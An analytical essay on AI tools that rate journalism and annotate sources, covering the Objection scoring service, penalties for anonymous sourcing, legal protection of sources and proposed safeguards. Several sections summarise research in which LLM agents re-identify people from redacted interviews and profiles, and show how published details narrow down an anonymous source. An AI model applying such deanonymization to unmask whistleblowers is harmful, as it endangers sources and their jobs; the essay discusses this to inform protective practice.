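A critic can fairly lower a story's rating if it doesn't explain how an anonymous source knows something and the reporter could have explained this without identifying anyone, because she has left out information that readers needed. Once she has disclosed as much as she safely can, any further deduction punishes her only for protecting the source.

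The critics expect such deductions to keep people from talking. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that Objection would put extra burdens on whistleblowers and reporters while local investigative work is already shrinking. Chris Vlasto, a former head of investigations at ABC News, argued that journalists should not lose points for using good anonymous sources. D'Souza did not deny that Objection might deter such sources. Asked about an Iranian dissident who could be killed for speaking openly, he said he admired people with the courage to do so, which does not address what readers lose if the dissident stays silent.

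It is plausible that Objection deters sources, but the size of the effect is unknown. Neither Ruane nor Vlasto pointed to a source who had stayed silent because of it. A source probably worries first about her employer, and may never have heard of an Honor Index. The effect on reporters could be larger, since they would see the score and might choose safer stories. Nobody would notice the stories they had dropped.

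### Who decides which stories count?

The Honor Index depends on which of a reporter's stories somebody challenges, although a reputation score should reflect her work as a whole. Suppose one reporter writes 200 stories about wealthy people, and two contain serious errors. The subjects pay to challenge four stories, including both of the bad ones. Her record on Objection is two losses in four challenges, although 99% of her stories were sound. Another reporter makes serious errors in 20 out of 200 stories about people who can't spare $2,000. Nobody challenges him, so his record has no losses.

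More accurate models would not fix this, because the comparison would be misleading even if the panel judged all four challenged stories correctly. A random sample of each reporter's work would be fairer, but people who want to clear their own names have little reason to pay for one.

Early verdicts might also influence later ones. Objection's *Glossary* lists "historical credibility signals" among the things its panel uses to reach a judgment. If these include the Honor Index, a reporter who loses her first case starts the second at a disadvantage, and losing that one lowers her score again. Using historical credibility signals also contradicts the company's promise in *How It Works* not to decide what is true "based on who said it".

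Objection says its $2,000 fee filters out frivolous complaints. The fee probably does discourage people who are only mildly annoyed, but it filters by wealth as much as by merit, because a billionaire with a bad case can pay it far more easily than a nurse with a good one. Customers could also pay extra to promote favourable findings on social media, according to Freund. D'Souza told Spear's, in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*, that wealthy clients want "an independent report" to clear them of an allegation. The report is less independent if the client chooses the allegation and pays for the publicity.

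Objection did not demand money from reporters to leave them alone, so one lawyer whom Freund quotes overstates the case in calling it "a high-tech protection racket for the rich and powerful". But it did invite authors to add a bounty, an extra payment to improve the quality and breadth of the investigation. A stranger could challenge a freelance writer, who would then have to pay for a more thorough defence.

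Salon predicted that the project would fail because reporters can ignore it. Verdicts bind only people who have agreed to arbitration, and they do not require anyone to retract a story or pay damages. Baum's experience partly supports the prediction, since he declined to defend his article and then wrote about the company, but he had editors and a well-known magazine behind him.

Objection offered a contract that people could ask a journalist to sign before an interview. By signing, the journalist agreed to let Objection arbitrate any later dispute. In the company's example, a fictional reporter signs without hesitation, but real reporters would probably refuse, at least while they could get the interview elsewhere. If many executives in one industry insisted on the contract, reporters who cover that industry would face a harder choice between access and independence.

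### Would scoring whole outlets be fairer?

A low-scoring story lowers a reporter's average more than the outlet's, because the outlet publishes more stories. Imagine a newspaper that publishes 1,000 stories, 20 of which rely on anonymous sources, and a tool that takes 30 points out of 100 from each of those 20. The newspaper's average falls by only 0.6 points. If one investigative reporter wrote all 20, half of her 40 stories, her average falls by 15 points, which might harm her much more than the smaller drop harms the newspaper.

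But readers can learn little about a particular story from an outlet's score, and outlets can use their scores as advertising. SAN, for example, displays its perfect NewsGuard score of 100 beneath its article on Objection.

Researchers can test outlet ratings more openly than Objection's verdicts. An Italian study compared ratings from LLMs and experts on six criteria, using 352 articles and 6,081 annotations. A design like this can show which criteria the models judge differently from humans, which a single reputation score would hide. But agreement between models and experts would not prove that the criteria are right. If both were told to deduct points for every anonymous source, they could agree perfectly and still mark down the Courier's water story.

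Outlet scores also depend on what counts as a separate story. On Perspectify, a single article published under several mastheads can make a pattern look broader than it is. Suppose the Courier belongs to a chain, and four sister papers reprint the water story. A tool that counts mastheads would count five newspapers relying on an anonymous employee, although one reporter chose to use that source and one editor approved it. If the story were wrong, it would look like five failures. Grouping near-identical articles before counting them would prevent this.

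### Interest from politicians and litigants

Five days after Objection opened, FBI director Kash Patel sued The Atlantic for $250 million. The magazine had reported claims of heavy drinking and unexplained absences, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources. Patel denies the claims. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche responded that "anonymously sourced hit pieces do not constitute journalism."

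D'Souza told SAN that this was exactly the kind of dispute Objection should resolve. It would also be a hard test of his ranking. If one untraceable source counts for nothing, so do two dozen, even if they work in different agencies and have never met. Yet their agreement should count for a lot if they saw the events separately, and for much less if they all heard the same rumour. The Atlantic's reporter could know which had happened, but Objection's panel could find out only if she told it who the sources were.

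D'Souza also claimed to have WhatsApp messages from "senior people in the administration", but would not say more. He named nobody and was promoting a new business, so his claim is weak evidence that officials were interested and no evidence that they used the service. Patel took his complaint to court.

A government could use such scores even without a binding verdict. Salon notes that the Trump administration has already excluded reporters from briefings. An official who wanted to keep a reporter out could cite her low Honor Index, which would sound more neutral than complaining about her last story.

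## Could the tools expose people who speak to reporters?

Low scores for anonymous sourcing may discourage people from talking to reporters, and similar software could help someone identify those who already have. No published case appears to show an annotation tool exposing a confidential source. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools are new and an employer who used one to find a leaker would have little reason to say so.

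The tools could expose sources in three ways. A newsroom's database may reveal private facts about the people it quotes, an outside AI company may hold a reporter's unpublished notes, and someone may identify an anonymous source by combining descriptions from several published stories.

### What newsroom databases hold

A source audit collects facts about sources that the story left out. Suppose the Courier quotes a teacher by name about the school budget, then emails her a survey for its audit. She answers that she is a lesbian and has epilepsy. Anyone who steals the database, or receives the spreadsheet by mistake, can see her name with both of these facts, which were not in the article. Some newsrooms have asked for a field for sexual orientation, and BBC teams can monitor disability and ethnicity. Because tools such as Source Matters save the answers for reuse, the details may stay in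 one searchable place for years.

Even published totals can help people identify sources if the numbers are small. If the Courier reported that one of the three teachers it quoted in March was disabled, their colleagues would start guessing which one.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation generally needs a specific legal ground to use these data, such as the person's explicit consent. The teacher could give consent on a clearly worded survey form, but a woman whose ethnicity a program guesses from her surname has not consented. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal someone's sexual orientation only indirectly, as a partner's name might. The same reasoning probably applies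 to guesses about ethnicity.

The GDPR also requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where they are needed for free expression, and these exemptions differ by country. Whether an audit would qualify is debatable, since it is meant to manage a newsroom, not to report a story. The United States has no general federal data protection law, so protection there depends largely on the state.

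### Who else can see a draft

A reporter's notes may contain a source's name, which a published story would include only if the newspaper chose to disclose it. If the Courier's editor pastes an early draft into a chatbot to check whether the draft explains every anonymous source, the AI company may still have a copy of a revealing detail that she later removes. The company's terms partly determine how long it keeps the copy, but a court can override them. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September.

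Some journalists have pasted confidential correspondence with sources into ChatGPT, according to a 2024 study by Brigham and colleagues that matched ChatGPT conversations in a public dataset to published news articles. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) cites the study. This is probably the closest documented case to exposure by an annotation tool, although the journalists were using ChatGPT to write articles rather than annotate them.

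Governments can also demand records from a technology company without approaching the newsroom. In a leak investigation, American prosecutors obtained an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of journalists' records. LinkedIn was not allowed to tell the journalists. The records would have shown whom the journalists had messaged but not what anyone wrote, according to *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ’s secret records grab* (Yemi, 2026).

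LinkedIn challenged the order, and in November 2026 a federal appeals court called it "substantially overbroad". According to Raw Story's *Appeals court shreds Trump DOJ’s secret bid to unmask confidential sources* (2026), the journalists had published nearly 1,000 articles in that period, and fewer than 5% seemed to be connected with the leak. The order would therefore have exposed people who had spoken to the journalists about unrelated matters. But the court did not cancel it. Kunzelman's *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026) reports that the judges sent the case back for the lower court to narrow the order, so it may still reveal some sources.

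The journalists could not contest an order they did not know about, so they were lucky that LinkedIn went to court. A newsroom that uses an outside AI service would depend on the company that runs it in the same way. The newsroom might also have more to lose, because an AI company could hold the notes themselves, not just a list of contacts. Running the model on the newsroom's own computers would avoid this particular problem.

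### How harmless details add up

The third route uses information the newspaper has already published, so it needs no database or private notes. Suppose Millbrook's water department has 60 employees, and the Courier follows its first story about the lead readings with four more. Each adds one detail about the anonymous employee to help readers judge what she knows. The numbers below are invented.

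| Detail in the story | Employees who fit this detail | Employees who fit every detail so far |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the water department | 60 | 60 |
| Sees the laboratory's lead readings | 12 | 12 |
| Joined before Paul Hahn became director | 25 | 5 |
| Is a woman | 24 | 2 |
| Attended a staff meeting in January | 9 | 1 |

Each detail fits at least nine people, but only one person fits all five. If the details were unrelated, the number of employees expected to fit them all would be:

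60 × 12/60 × 25/60 × 24/60 × 9/60 = 0.3

A result well below one means that a second employee is unlikely to fit every detail by chance. Real details are often related, so each added detail may rule out fewer people. For example, employees who see the lead readings are probably more likely than others to attend a meeting about them. Still, a few details can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of Americans.

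Hahn could do this without software by comparing five stories with a staff list. Software would help more with a search through years of coverage or many newspapers. A table of annotations that helps editors check their sourcing would also give someone trying to identify a leaker most of the clues in one place.

The result could also point to the wrong person, because the table can't show whether two descriptions refer to the same employee. Suppose the detail about the January meeting came from a second employee. Of the two women who fit the first four details, the real source might be the one who missed the meeting, and Hahn would blame the one who attended.

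Following good practice in each story isn't enough to avoid this problem. Every detail in the table answers a reasonable question about how the employee knows what she claims to know, and an editor who reviewed only the latest story might see nothing wrong with it.

### Can LLMs identify people from redacted text?

Recent research suggests that LLMs can sometimes identify people whose names have been removed. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, some of them partly redacted. Li studied 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and found that widely available LLMs could match six of the interviews to specific publications. Some of these were dissertations, which have only one author. In several interviews, only the combined answers revealed the scientist's project. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to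 the release of their interviews, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tested an LLM system on the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, an online forum, after removing direct identifiers. The system correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases, about one in ten of the names it gave. That error rate would be alarming if an employer used the names to decide whom to dismiss. The researchers caution that these users were easier to identify than most, since all of them had publicly linked their accounts to their real names.

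In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI systems could identify the people behind interviews. They used 822 invented interviews based on real people so that they could check every answer. The best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Hiding names and similar identifiers did not help much. In a sample of interviews whose subjects LLMs had been able to identify, at least one system still named the right person in 85% after these details were hidden. Replacing revealing details with false ones roughly halved the systems' average accuracy, but a newspaper can't do this without deceiving its readers.

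These results probably overstate what a stranger could do with an ordinary news story. Everyone in Wen and Li's interviews had information about themselves on public web pages. The interviews also contained about 800 words of each person's answers, whereas the Courier's first story describes the employee in 14 words. When Wen and Li searched for matches to all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), though some they could not confirm may also have been correct.

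An employer can search for a source more easily than a stranger can. Hahn already knows that the source is one of 60 people, so he does not have to search the whole internet. He may also have their job descriptions, calendars and computer records. None of the three studies tested anonymous news sources or gave the LLM an employer's files, so we can't infer from them how often such a search would succeed. Li expects the risk to grow as models improve and more information becomes public. If so, a description that is safe to publish today might identify the source in a few years.

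### Phone records already expose sources

People were hunting for reporters' sources long before LLMs, often through telephone records. Vincent Kearney covered politics and security for BBC Northern Ireland between 2006 and 2019. In 2006 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, obtained his billing data and asked who owned the numbers in contact with his phone. In 2009 it sought all the call data from his mobile, this time stating that it wanted to identify his sources.

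The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) also obtained Kearney's data several times. In 2014 it requested about 34 days of call records for a person it suspected of being his source. In a separate investigation, London's Metropolitan Police collected more than three months of Kearney's own records, including data on where his phone had been.

In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears complaints about covert surveillance in the United Kingdom, found that these intrusions were unlawful and disproportionate. It awarded Kearney £10,000 from MI5 and £10,000 from the PSNI, whose chief constable apologised. The tribunal did not rule out such requests altogether. Some of the requests in Kearney's case followed the murder of a police officer in 2009, when a caller claiming to represent the killers had rung him. The tribunal thought it "quite possible" that the police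 could have justified those requests if they had applied the correct legal test.

Call records can expose a source even without the content of the calls. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal noted that an authority may need only these records and other information it already holds. That other information could include published descriptions of the source. In the Millbrook example, five employees still fit the description after the third story. If phone records showed that only one of them had called the Courier, an investigator could identify her without waiting for the last two stories.

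Since 2015, British police have needed a judge's approval to search a journalist's call records for a source. *MI5 and police illegally grabbed journalist's call records to find sources* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that law enforcement officials still made 106 applications in 2024 for confidential material that would identify a journalist's source, 11 of them for call data.

AI tools therefore add to an existing risk, and how much they add depends on who is trying to identify the source. A security service that can already get phone records may gain little from annotated news stories. A company or a rich individual usually can't get a reporter's call records, so published descriptions of the source may be their best evidence.

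### Legal protection in Europe

The tribunal applied the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state may interfere with the confidentiality of a journalist's sources only for an "overriding requirement in the public interest". In two British cases, the European Court of Human Rights held that a company's wish to stop further leaks and identify a disloyal employee was not enough. If Millbrook were in Europe, Hahn would need a stronger reason to obtain a court order against the Courier.

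EU countries also have the European Media Freedom Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1083*, 2024), which has applied in full since August 2025. Article 4 bars member states from forcing news organisations or their editorial staff to disclose information that could identify a source, and from searching or monitoring journalists to get it. The protection extends to anyone who might have such information because of a "regular or professional relationship" with the news organisation. This could plausibly include a company that supplies the organisation's AI tools, although the article does not mention AI. It is less clear whether it would include the company behind a free chatbot that one reporter uses occasionally.

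Despite the ban, a state can still demand the information if a law allows it, an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case, and the demand is proportionate. A court or another independent body must normally approve the demand first. A state can use spyware, which secretly extracts data from a phone or computer, only under further conditions, including that the investigation concerns a sufficiently serious crime. In *Article 4 of the European media freedom act*, Kermer (2024) sees several possible loopholes and argues that Article 4 in effect legalises the use of spyware. The exceptions leave room for abuse, but the requirement for independent approval would have made MI5's requests in 2006 harder, since they did not mention that Kearney was a journalist.

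### Legal protection in the United States

Legal protection is less consistent in the United States. Most states have shield laws that limit when a court can make reporters name their sources, but there is no federal shield law. In federal cases, reporters rely on court precedents and the Justice Department's rules.

A case from July 2026 shows how much can depend on the judge. The New York Times had reported security concerns about President Trump's new Air Force One, a gift from Qatar. *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026) reports that two days after the first article, prosecutors issued subpoenas that would have forced three reporters to testify about their sources. Prosecutors also sought phone records.

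Judge Arun Subramanian pointed out that precedent and the department's own policy make such demands a last resort, and asked how the government could have reached that point after two days. The prosecutor replied that it had, given what it knew then, and argued that the attorney general's approval could override the protections anyway. The government withdrew the subpoenas on July 23 after the judge said he would otherwise cancel them, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026), but the leak investigation continued.

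Prosecutors in the case had also subpoenaed the phone records of one journalist's mother and two reporters' spouses. The prosecutors apologised, explaining that public databases had wrongly linked the relatives' numbers to the reporters. Software that combines public information to find a source could make similar mistakes, and an employee it wrongly identified might never find out why she was under suspicion.

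Private litigants can also demand the names of journalists' sources. A scientist has subpoenaed the journalist Catherine Herridge to find out who gave her information. Stern (2026), in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, urges the Supreme Court to take the case and warns that investigative reporting will suffer if it does not. As of late November, the court had not yet agreed to hear it.

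Source-protection laws mainly limit what courts and governments can force people to reveal, so they do little about the third route. Hahn needs no subpoena to run an annotation tool on the Courier's published stories. In Europe, data protection law might restrict how he uses the results, and whistleblower laws may protect the employee from dismissal in some places. But she could invoke those laws only after Hahn had identified her, and she might have to prove that he dismissed her for talking to the newspaper.

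## What safeguards have been proposed, and which risks do they meet?

Most of the proposed safeguards apply ordinary editorial habits to software, such as testing the tool, checking its output, keeping no more private information than necessary, and correcting mistakes when people complain. A newsroom can do most of this by itself. Companies that score other people's journalism have less reason to do it, and the codes on AI in journalism mostly don't cover these companies.

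### Testing tools in public

Researchers at Stanford and DeepMind recommend evaluating AI tools with small tests of particular tasks. The AI companies' own tests rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*. In the same magazine's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, objects that "vibe checks", such as trying an annotation tool on a few stories to see whether the results look right, reveal only which chatbot's style somebody prefers.

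Santa Clara's benchmark is a test of this kind. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics has published the prompts, scoring code and data for anyone to reuse. An editor could run a newer model on the same stories, or on her own if she first annotated them by hand. Open data also make it harder for a seller to advertise one flattering figure, because a rival or sceptical researcher can repeat the test.

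The benchmark still lacks a separate error rate for each type of source, and its 17 anonymous statements are too few to provide one for anonymous sources. If a model found 14 of them, its recall would be 82%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 94%. Researchers would need about 250 anonymous statements to estimate recall to within five percentage points. At the benchmark's current rate, that would mean annotating more than 600 stories, so it would take less work to pick stories that rely heavily on anonymous sources.

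The main drawback is the time annotators must spend. Publishing the test stories also means they can end up in the training data of later models, raising those models' scores without making them better on new stories. Keeping a few stories secret for a final check would reduce this problem.

### Reviewing annotations and asking sources about themselves

Santa Clara's toolkit for WordPress has a fairly detailed system for human review. When a staff member corrects the name of the person quoted, the toolkit checks whether the newsroom already has a source by that name. Vincent explains that it also logs who confirmed an article's annotations and when. If a monthly total looks odd, an editor can find out whether anyone checked the entries behind it.

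Reviewing every entry the tool produces takes longer than it sounds. The benchmark's stories average 15 sourced statements each. If the Courier publishes 80 stories a month and its tool finds 80% of the statements, a reviewer has 960 entries to check, which takes eight hours at 30 seconds each. She would catch wrong speakers and invented statements, but none of the 240 statements the tool missed. Annotating a few random stories from scratch would show her which kinds of statement the tool misses, so she might do better to split the eight hours between the two tasks.

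It is unclear how many errors human reviewers catch. In a note to Dungee's October 2026 review, Amy Mitchell, director of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), lists the effectiveness of human review among the questions that need new research. A newsroom could estimate this roughly by planting 20 wrong entries in a month's annotations and counting how many its reviewer corrects. The reviewer may well correct fewer after a year of using a tool that is usually right.

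The best way to correct entries for gender and ethnicity is to ask the sources themselves, for example through surveys like the American Press Institute's. This improves individual entries, but the totals can still be wrong because some people do not answer. Suppose the Courier quotes 100 people, 70 of them white and 30 from ethnic minorities. If 70% of the white sources reply and only half of the others do, the survey will count 49 white people and 15 others, which puts the minority share at 23% instead of 30%. Editors should therefore publish the number of people who did not answer beside the percentages.

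No published study appears to have compared survey answers with software's guesses about the same news sources. Surveys also take up reporters' time and create private records that a thief or an employer's lawyer might want.

### Reporting totals

Totals for a whole newsroom are harder to use against a reporter than individual scores, and chance affects them less. The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, takes a similar approach to ratings. According to its *FAQ*, it sets a standard for news outlets and assesses their procedures without judging individual articles.

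Santa Clara's toolkit produces monthly charts for the whole site and for each author, and Vincent notes that a newsroom can limit which staff see the dashboard. An editor could use the site's chart in meetings and let reporters look at their own in private, but then she couldn't tell which reporters need help finding new sources unless they asked.

It is still unclear whether reporters keep better records under this arrangement. A newspaper chain could test this by giving managers at half of its papers the individual figures and comparing how many entries go missing in the two groups.

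To keep small totals from exposing sources, a newsroom could withhold the count for any group with fewer than, say, ten people, as statistical agencies often do. It would also have to check that readers can't calculate a withheld count from the published ones. If the Courier withholds the number of disabled sources in March but publishes the figures for January, February and the whole quarter, a reader can find the March number by subtraction.

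### Keeping less data

GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, advises reporters to encrypt what sources give them, delete it securely when asked, and remove hidden identifying details from documents. Tiny dots from a printer appear to have led to the identification of Reality Winner, an American who leaked a secret intelligence report. The same caution applies to source audits. Once the Courier has added a teacher's survey answers to its quarterly totals, it could delete her name, though it would then have to ask her again next time.

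The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* (2024) include a checklist of questions for newsrooms to ask before signing a contract with an outside company that will receive their data. The questions cover where the company stores the data, who can see the output, whether the company will reuse the newsroom's content, and whether it will delete that content if the newsroom changes supplier. A small newspaper may not have the bargaining power to insist on good terms, and a promise to delete data can't override a court order to keep it.

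Running the model on the newsroom's own computers avoids both difficulties but probably makes the results somewhat less accurate. The best downloadable model in the Santa Clara test, a version of DeepSeek's V3, found 73% of the sourced statements, ten percentage points below the best model overall, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Newer downloadable models are likely to do better, though the largest need expensive hardware. A sensible compromise would be to use a local model for notes and drafts and an outside service for published stories, which are already public.

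None of this stops someone from combining details in published stories to identify a source. Before adding another detail about an anonymous source, an editor could reread everything her paper has printed about that source and estimate how many people would still fit the description. An annotation tool could collect the passages for her, preferably on her own computer, and she should delete the collection afterwards. The check would take a few minutes per story, but nobody appears to have tested how accurate these estimates are.

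### Disclosing who is behind a score

A reader who sees a score should be able to find out who owns the tool, who paid for the check and how the tool reached its result. The International Fact-Checking Network, a body at Poynter that certifies fact-checkers, already discloses its own income, expenses and staff. The Journalism Trust Initiative standard requires news outlets to name their owners and rank their sources of revenue from largest to smallest.

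A scoring company could follow the same rules at almost no cost, but general information about its funding would not be enough. If Paul Hahn paid to challenge the Courier's story about the water, the company should disclose his payment in the verdict itself.

Disclosing the method carries more risk, because publishers can then tailor articles to raise their scores. If a formula rewards links to documents, some will link to more brochures. But reporters cannot contest a deduction they think is wrong if the formula is secret, and I expect secrecy to do more harm than the extra links.

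Disclosure will probably help journalists and researchers who examine the scores more than it helps ordinary readers, since few participants in the experiments on explanatory boxes looked at the boxes.

### A right to reply and to corrections

Under Lead Stories' *Code of Principles*, people who dispute one of the American site's fact-checks can appeal to the site, and those who think it has broken the International Fact-Checking Network's code can complain to the network. A scoring company that hears its own appeals offers only the first option, and it has an interest in defending its verdicts.

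Corrections also have to reach the people who saw the mistake. Under the Journalism Trust Initiative standard, outlets must follow good practice in correcting errors, such as placing the correction as prominently as the original. For a reporter's score, this would mean recalculating the average and notifying any search engine or advertiser that had received the old figure.

A right to reply is least useful to a reporter with a confidential source. The Courier could point out that an investigator had used the wrong year's water report, but it could not identify the employee who was its source. A fair procedure would let the paper answer that it can't show its evidence without exposing a source, and would then leave the claim undecided. It would also allow more than the 24 hours Objection gave authors.

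Appeals cost money because people have to read them. A company could show whether its procedure works by publishing how many appeals it receives and how many succeed, but there seem to be no such published figures for AI scores of journalism.

### Should a score fall whenever a source is anonymous?

The simplest way to score anonymity is to take points off for every anonymous source. Software can do this cheaply and consistently. But it would deduct the same amount for the employee who revealed Millbrook's lead readings as for a White House aide who praised the president anonymously.

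Under the alternative, a story with an anonymous source loses points only if it doesn't explain why the reporter withheld the name or how she corroborated the claim. The Courier's story does well on the first count, since it mentions the employee's fear of dismissal, but less well on corroboration. Hahn's email suggests that managers wanted to keep something from residents, but he wrote it in February, so it does not establish that they had known about the lead since January. The Courier could strengthen the story by reporting whether a laboratory document or a second employee confirmed the date.

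In its 2014 code, the Society of Professional Journalists asks reporters to explain why they granted a source anonymity. The International Fact-Checking Network (2021) asks fact-checkers to give readers enough detail about sources to repeat a fact-check, or as much detail as possible if full disclosure could endanger a source.

The Journalism Trust Initiative standard requires outlets to have procedures for granting anonymity and adds that the reason "should be clarified for the public". The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an outlet could meet the requirement without ever telling readers why a source is anonymous. This leaves room for cases in which the reason would identify the source.

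Current tools can't check explanations reliably. The best model in the Santa Clara test matched the human annotation of a source's justification 56% of the time. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 anonymous statements and explains the anonymity in 70 of them. If a tool finds 56% of those explanations and correctly reports none for the other 30 statements, it will list 61 statements as unexplained, but 31 of them, about half, will have an explanation.

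The real error rate could be higher or lower, because the 56% covers every type of source and measures whether a tool can find the reason for including a source, not the reason for withholding the name. The benchmark also has no unexplained anonymous sources to test a tool on, and no column for corroboration.

Corroboration is even harder to check. Software can find a sentence reporting that two other people confirmed an account, but it can't tell whether both heard it from the first source. Stock phrases create a similar problem, because reporters could easily add an explanation for anonymity such as "who was not authorised to speak publicly" to every story if a score depended on it.

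Researchers could start by annotating a few hundred anonymous statements, including some where the article doesn't explain the anonymity. They would record separately the reason for anonymity, how the source knows, and what supports the claim. Until a tool does well when tested on these statements, it would be safer to have it highlight the relevant passages for an editor without deducting points. The editor can also ask the reporter why the source is anonymous, even if the paper can't print the reason.

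### Which codes cover outside scorers?

Newsrooms have many general principles on AI. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* reviewed 30 recent papers on the subject, but CNTI's *AI Basic Training* (2026) says newsrooms offer little practical guidance. The international codes are often just as general.

Reporters Without Borders and 16 partners published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism in November 2023. The charter is for journalists, newsrooms and media outlets, according to the European Federation of Journalists' notice *EFJ and 16 partners support Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023). MediaPost's *Reporters Without Borders Issues Charter On AI And Journalism* reports that one of its ten principles is that people must remain central to editorial decisions. The charter also calls for AI systems to respect privacy and data protection, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Journalism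 associations set rules for AI*. An editor could cite these principles if her publisher wanted software to decide which sources were acceptable, but Objection's customers could ignore them.

The Council of Europe's guidelines recommend that one person, typically the editor-in-chief, be accountable for a newsroom's AI systems. They also recommend that the newsroom assess the risks to other people's rights and keep monitoring each system after adopting it. Human oversight is particularly important where the output has concrete consequences for individuals. The Council of Europe counts anyone whose rights an AI system affects as a "subject" of that system, which would include a source whose ethnicity a program guesses and arguably a reporter whose work it scores.

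The guidelines are not legally binding, but they address technology companies as well as newsrooms. Most of the duties concern companies that supply news organisations or platforms that distribute news, so a business that sells verdicts to the subjects of stories fits neither description well. The closest thing to a rule for scorers is in an annex, which summarises earlier Council of Europe advice that criteria for identifying reliable content should be subject to independent review. This would be a good rule for a feed that ranks stories by their sources.

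The International Fact-Checking Network's code would suit outside scorers better than the other codes, because its signatories also judge other people's claims. They promise to apply the same standard to every claim and not to concentrate on any one side. The outside assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants, according to the network's *Commit to Transparency*. A company that checks whatever its paying customers challenge would struggle to meet the code, but it doesn't have to apply to become a signatory. The network had 163 active signatories in March 2026, with 22 more organisations renewing, according to the Demagog Association (2026), one of its members. Poynter reported that signatories approved a revision of the code that was due to take effect in March 2020, well before LLMs could annotate a news story.

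The Journalism Trust Initiative's standard dates from December 2019. It requires outlets to label news that algorithms generate and to state their policy on algorithms that select or distribute news. It has no clause on annotating sources. The initiative says that more than 2,600 news organisations in 135 countries use the standard and that over 900 have published reports on how well they meet it. To be certified, an outlet pays an independent firm for an audit, and the certificate lasts two years. The standard applies to those who produce and distribute journalism, including bloggers, but not to companies that only score it.

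The standard can itself become a kind of score, because its promoters encourage advertisers and platforms to favour outlets that meet it. They also point out that the preamble to the European Media Freedom Act mentions it. Electron Libre's *Journalism Trust Initiative* objects that governments should not use a private benchmark in policies that affect free expression. The objection has some force, because a small newspaper with sound reporting but no money for an audit could lose readers or advertising to a certified rival.

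### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is binding law, but little of it concerns source annotation. Since August 2, 2025, companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had new transparency and copyright duties, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. These duties do not require a business that scores reporters with such a model to publish its error rates.

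Article 50 of the Act is a little more relevant. It requires anyone who uses AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A scoring company with European readers might therefore have to label its verdicts as AI-written. Such a label would have changed little for Objection, which already advertised its use of AI.

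The Act may have more effect inside newsrooms. It treats AI systems that employers use to evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. A newspaper that used source-audit software in pay reviews could fall under these rules, but one that used it only to track newsroom totals probably would not. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

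Data protection law may offer reporters more than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them, and a reporter's score arguably counts as personal data. A scoring company might reply that its verdicts are opinions, or claim the exemption for journalism, and how a court would rule is hard to predict.

### How newsrooms decide whether a tool is good enough

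CNTI's October 2026 review found little research that could help news providers choose between AI tools. The existing research does not address the business side of journalism, so Dungee starts with practices from other fields. Evaluators in those fields mostly begin with a tool's output because they cannot in practice examine its inner workings. Even engineers find it difficult to evaluate these tools, and comparing lists of features is not enough.

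In her note to the review, Mitchell explains that early newsroom uses of AI mostly produced content directly, and providers judged them against a goal of 100% accuracy. Staff now use AI in more complicated ways, and no single measure suits them all. The right tool depends on the problem, the data, the newsroom's capacity and how staff will use the results.

Testing a tool separately for each use suits source annotation well, because one overall accuracy score would mislead editors with different needs. An editor measuring her paper's reliance on city hall mainly needs the tool to find the same share of official sources as of resident sources. For an editor looking for unexplained anonymity, false alarms matter more.

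Mitchell also asks how newsrooms should adjust their evaluations when models change. An editor could keep a small set of hand-annotated stories and rerun the test after each update, provided she knows about the update. The Council of Europe asks technology companies to give newsrooms ample warning of changes, since even small ones can have large consequences.

### Risks, safeguards and evidence

Few of these safeguards have had a test of their own, so much of the evidence in the table is indirect.

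| Risk | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A tool misses some groups' statements more often than others' | Open benchmarks with error rates for each type of source | Santa Clara's data are public, but include only 17 anonymous statements and no published scores by type |
| A tool names the wrong speaker or invents a statement | Human review, with a log of who checked what | The WordPress toolkit supports it; how many errors reviewers catch is unknown |
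| A program guesses a source's gender or ethnicity wrongly | Asking sources to describe themselves | Several newsrooms do this, but missing replies can distort the totals |
| Managers judge reporters on small or incomplete counts | Newsroom totals, with individual figures for the reporter only | No published comparison with individual scoring |
| Private data leak, or a court demands them from an AI company | Early deletion and local models | Court orders show that the risk is real; the best downloadable model found 73% of statements, against 84% for the best overall |
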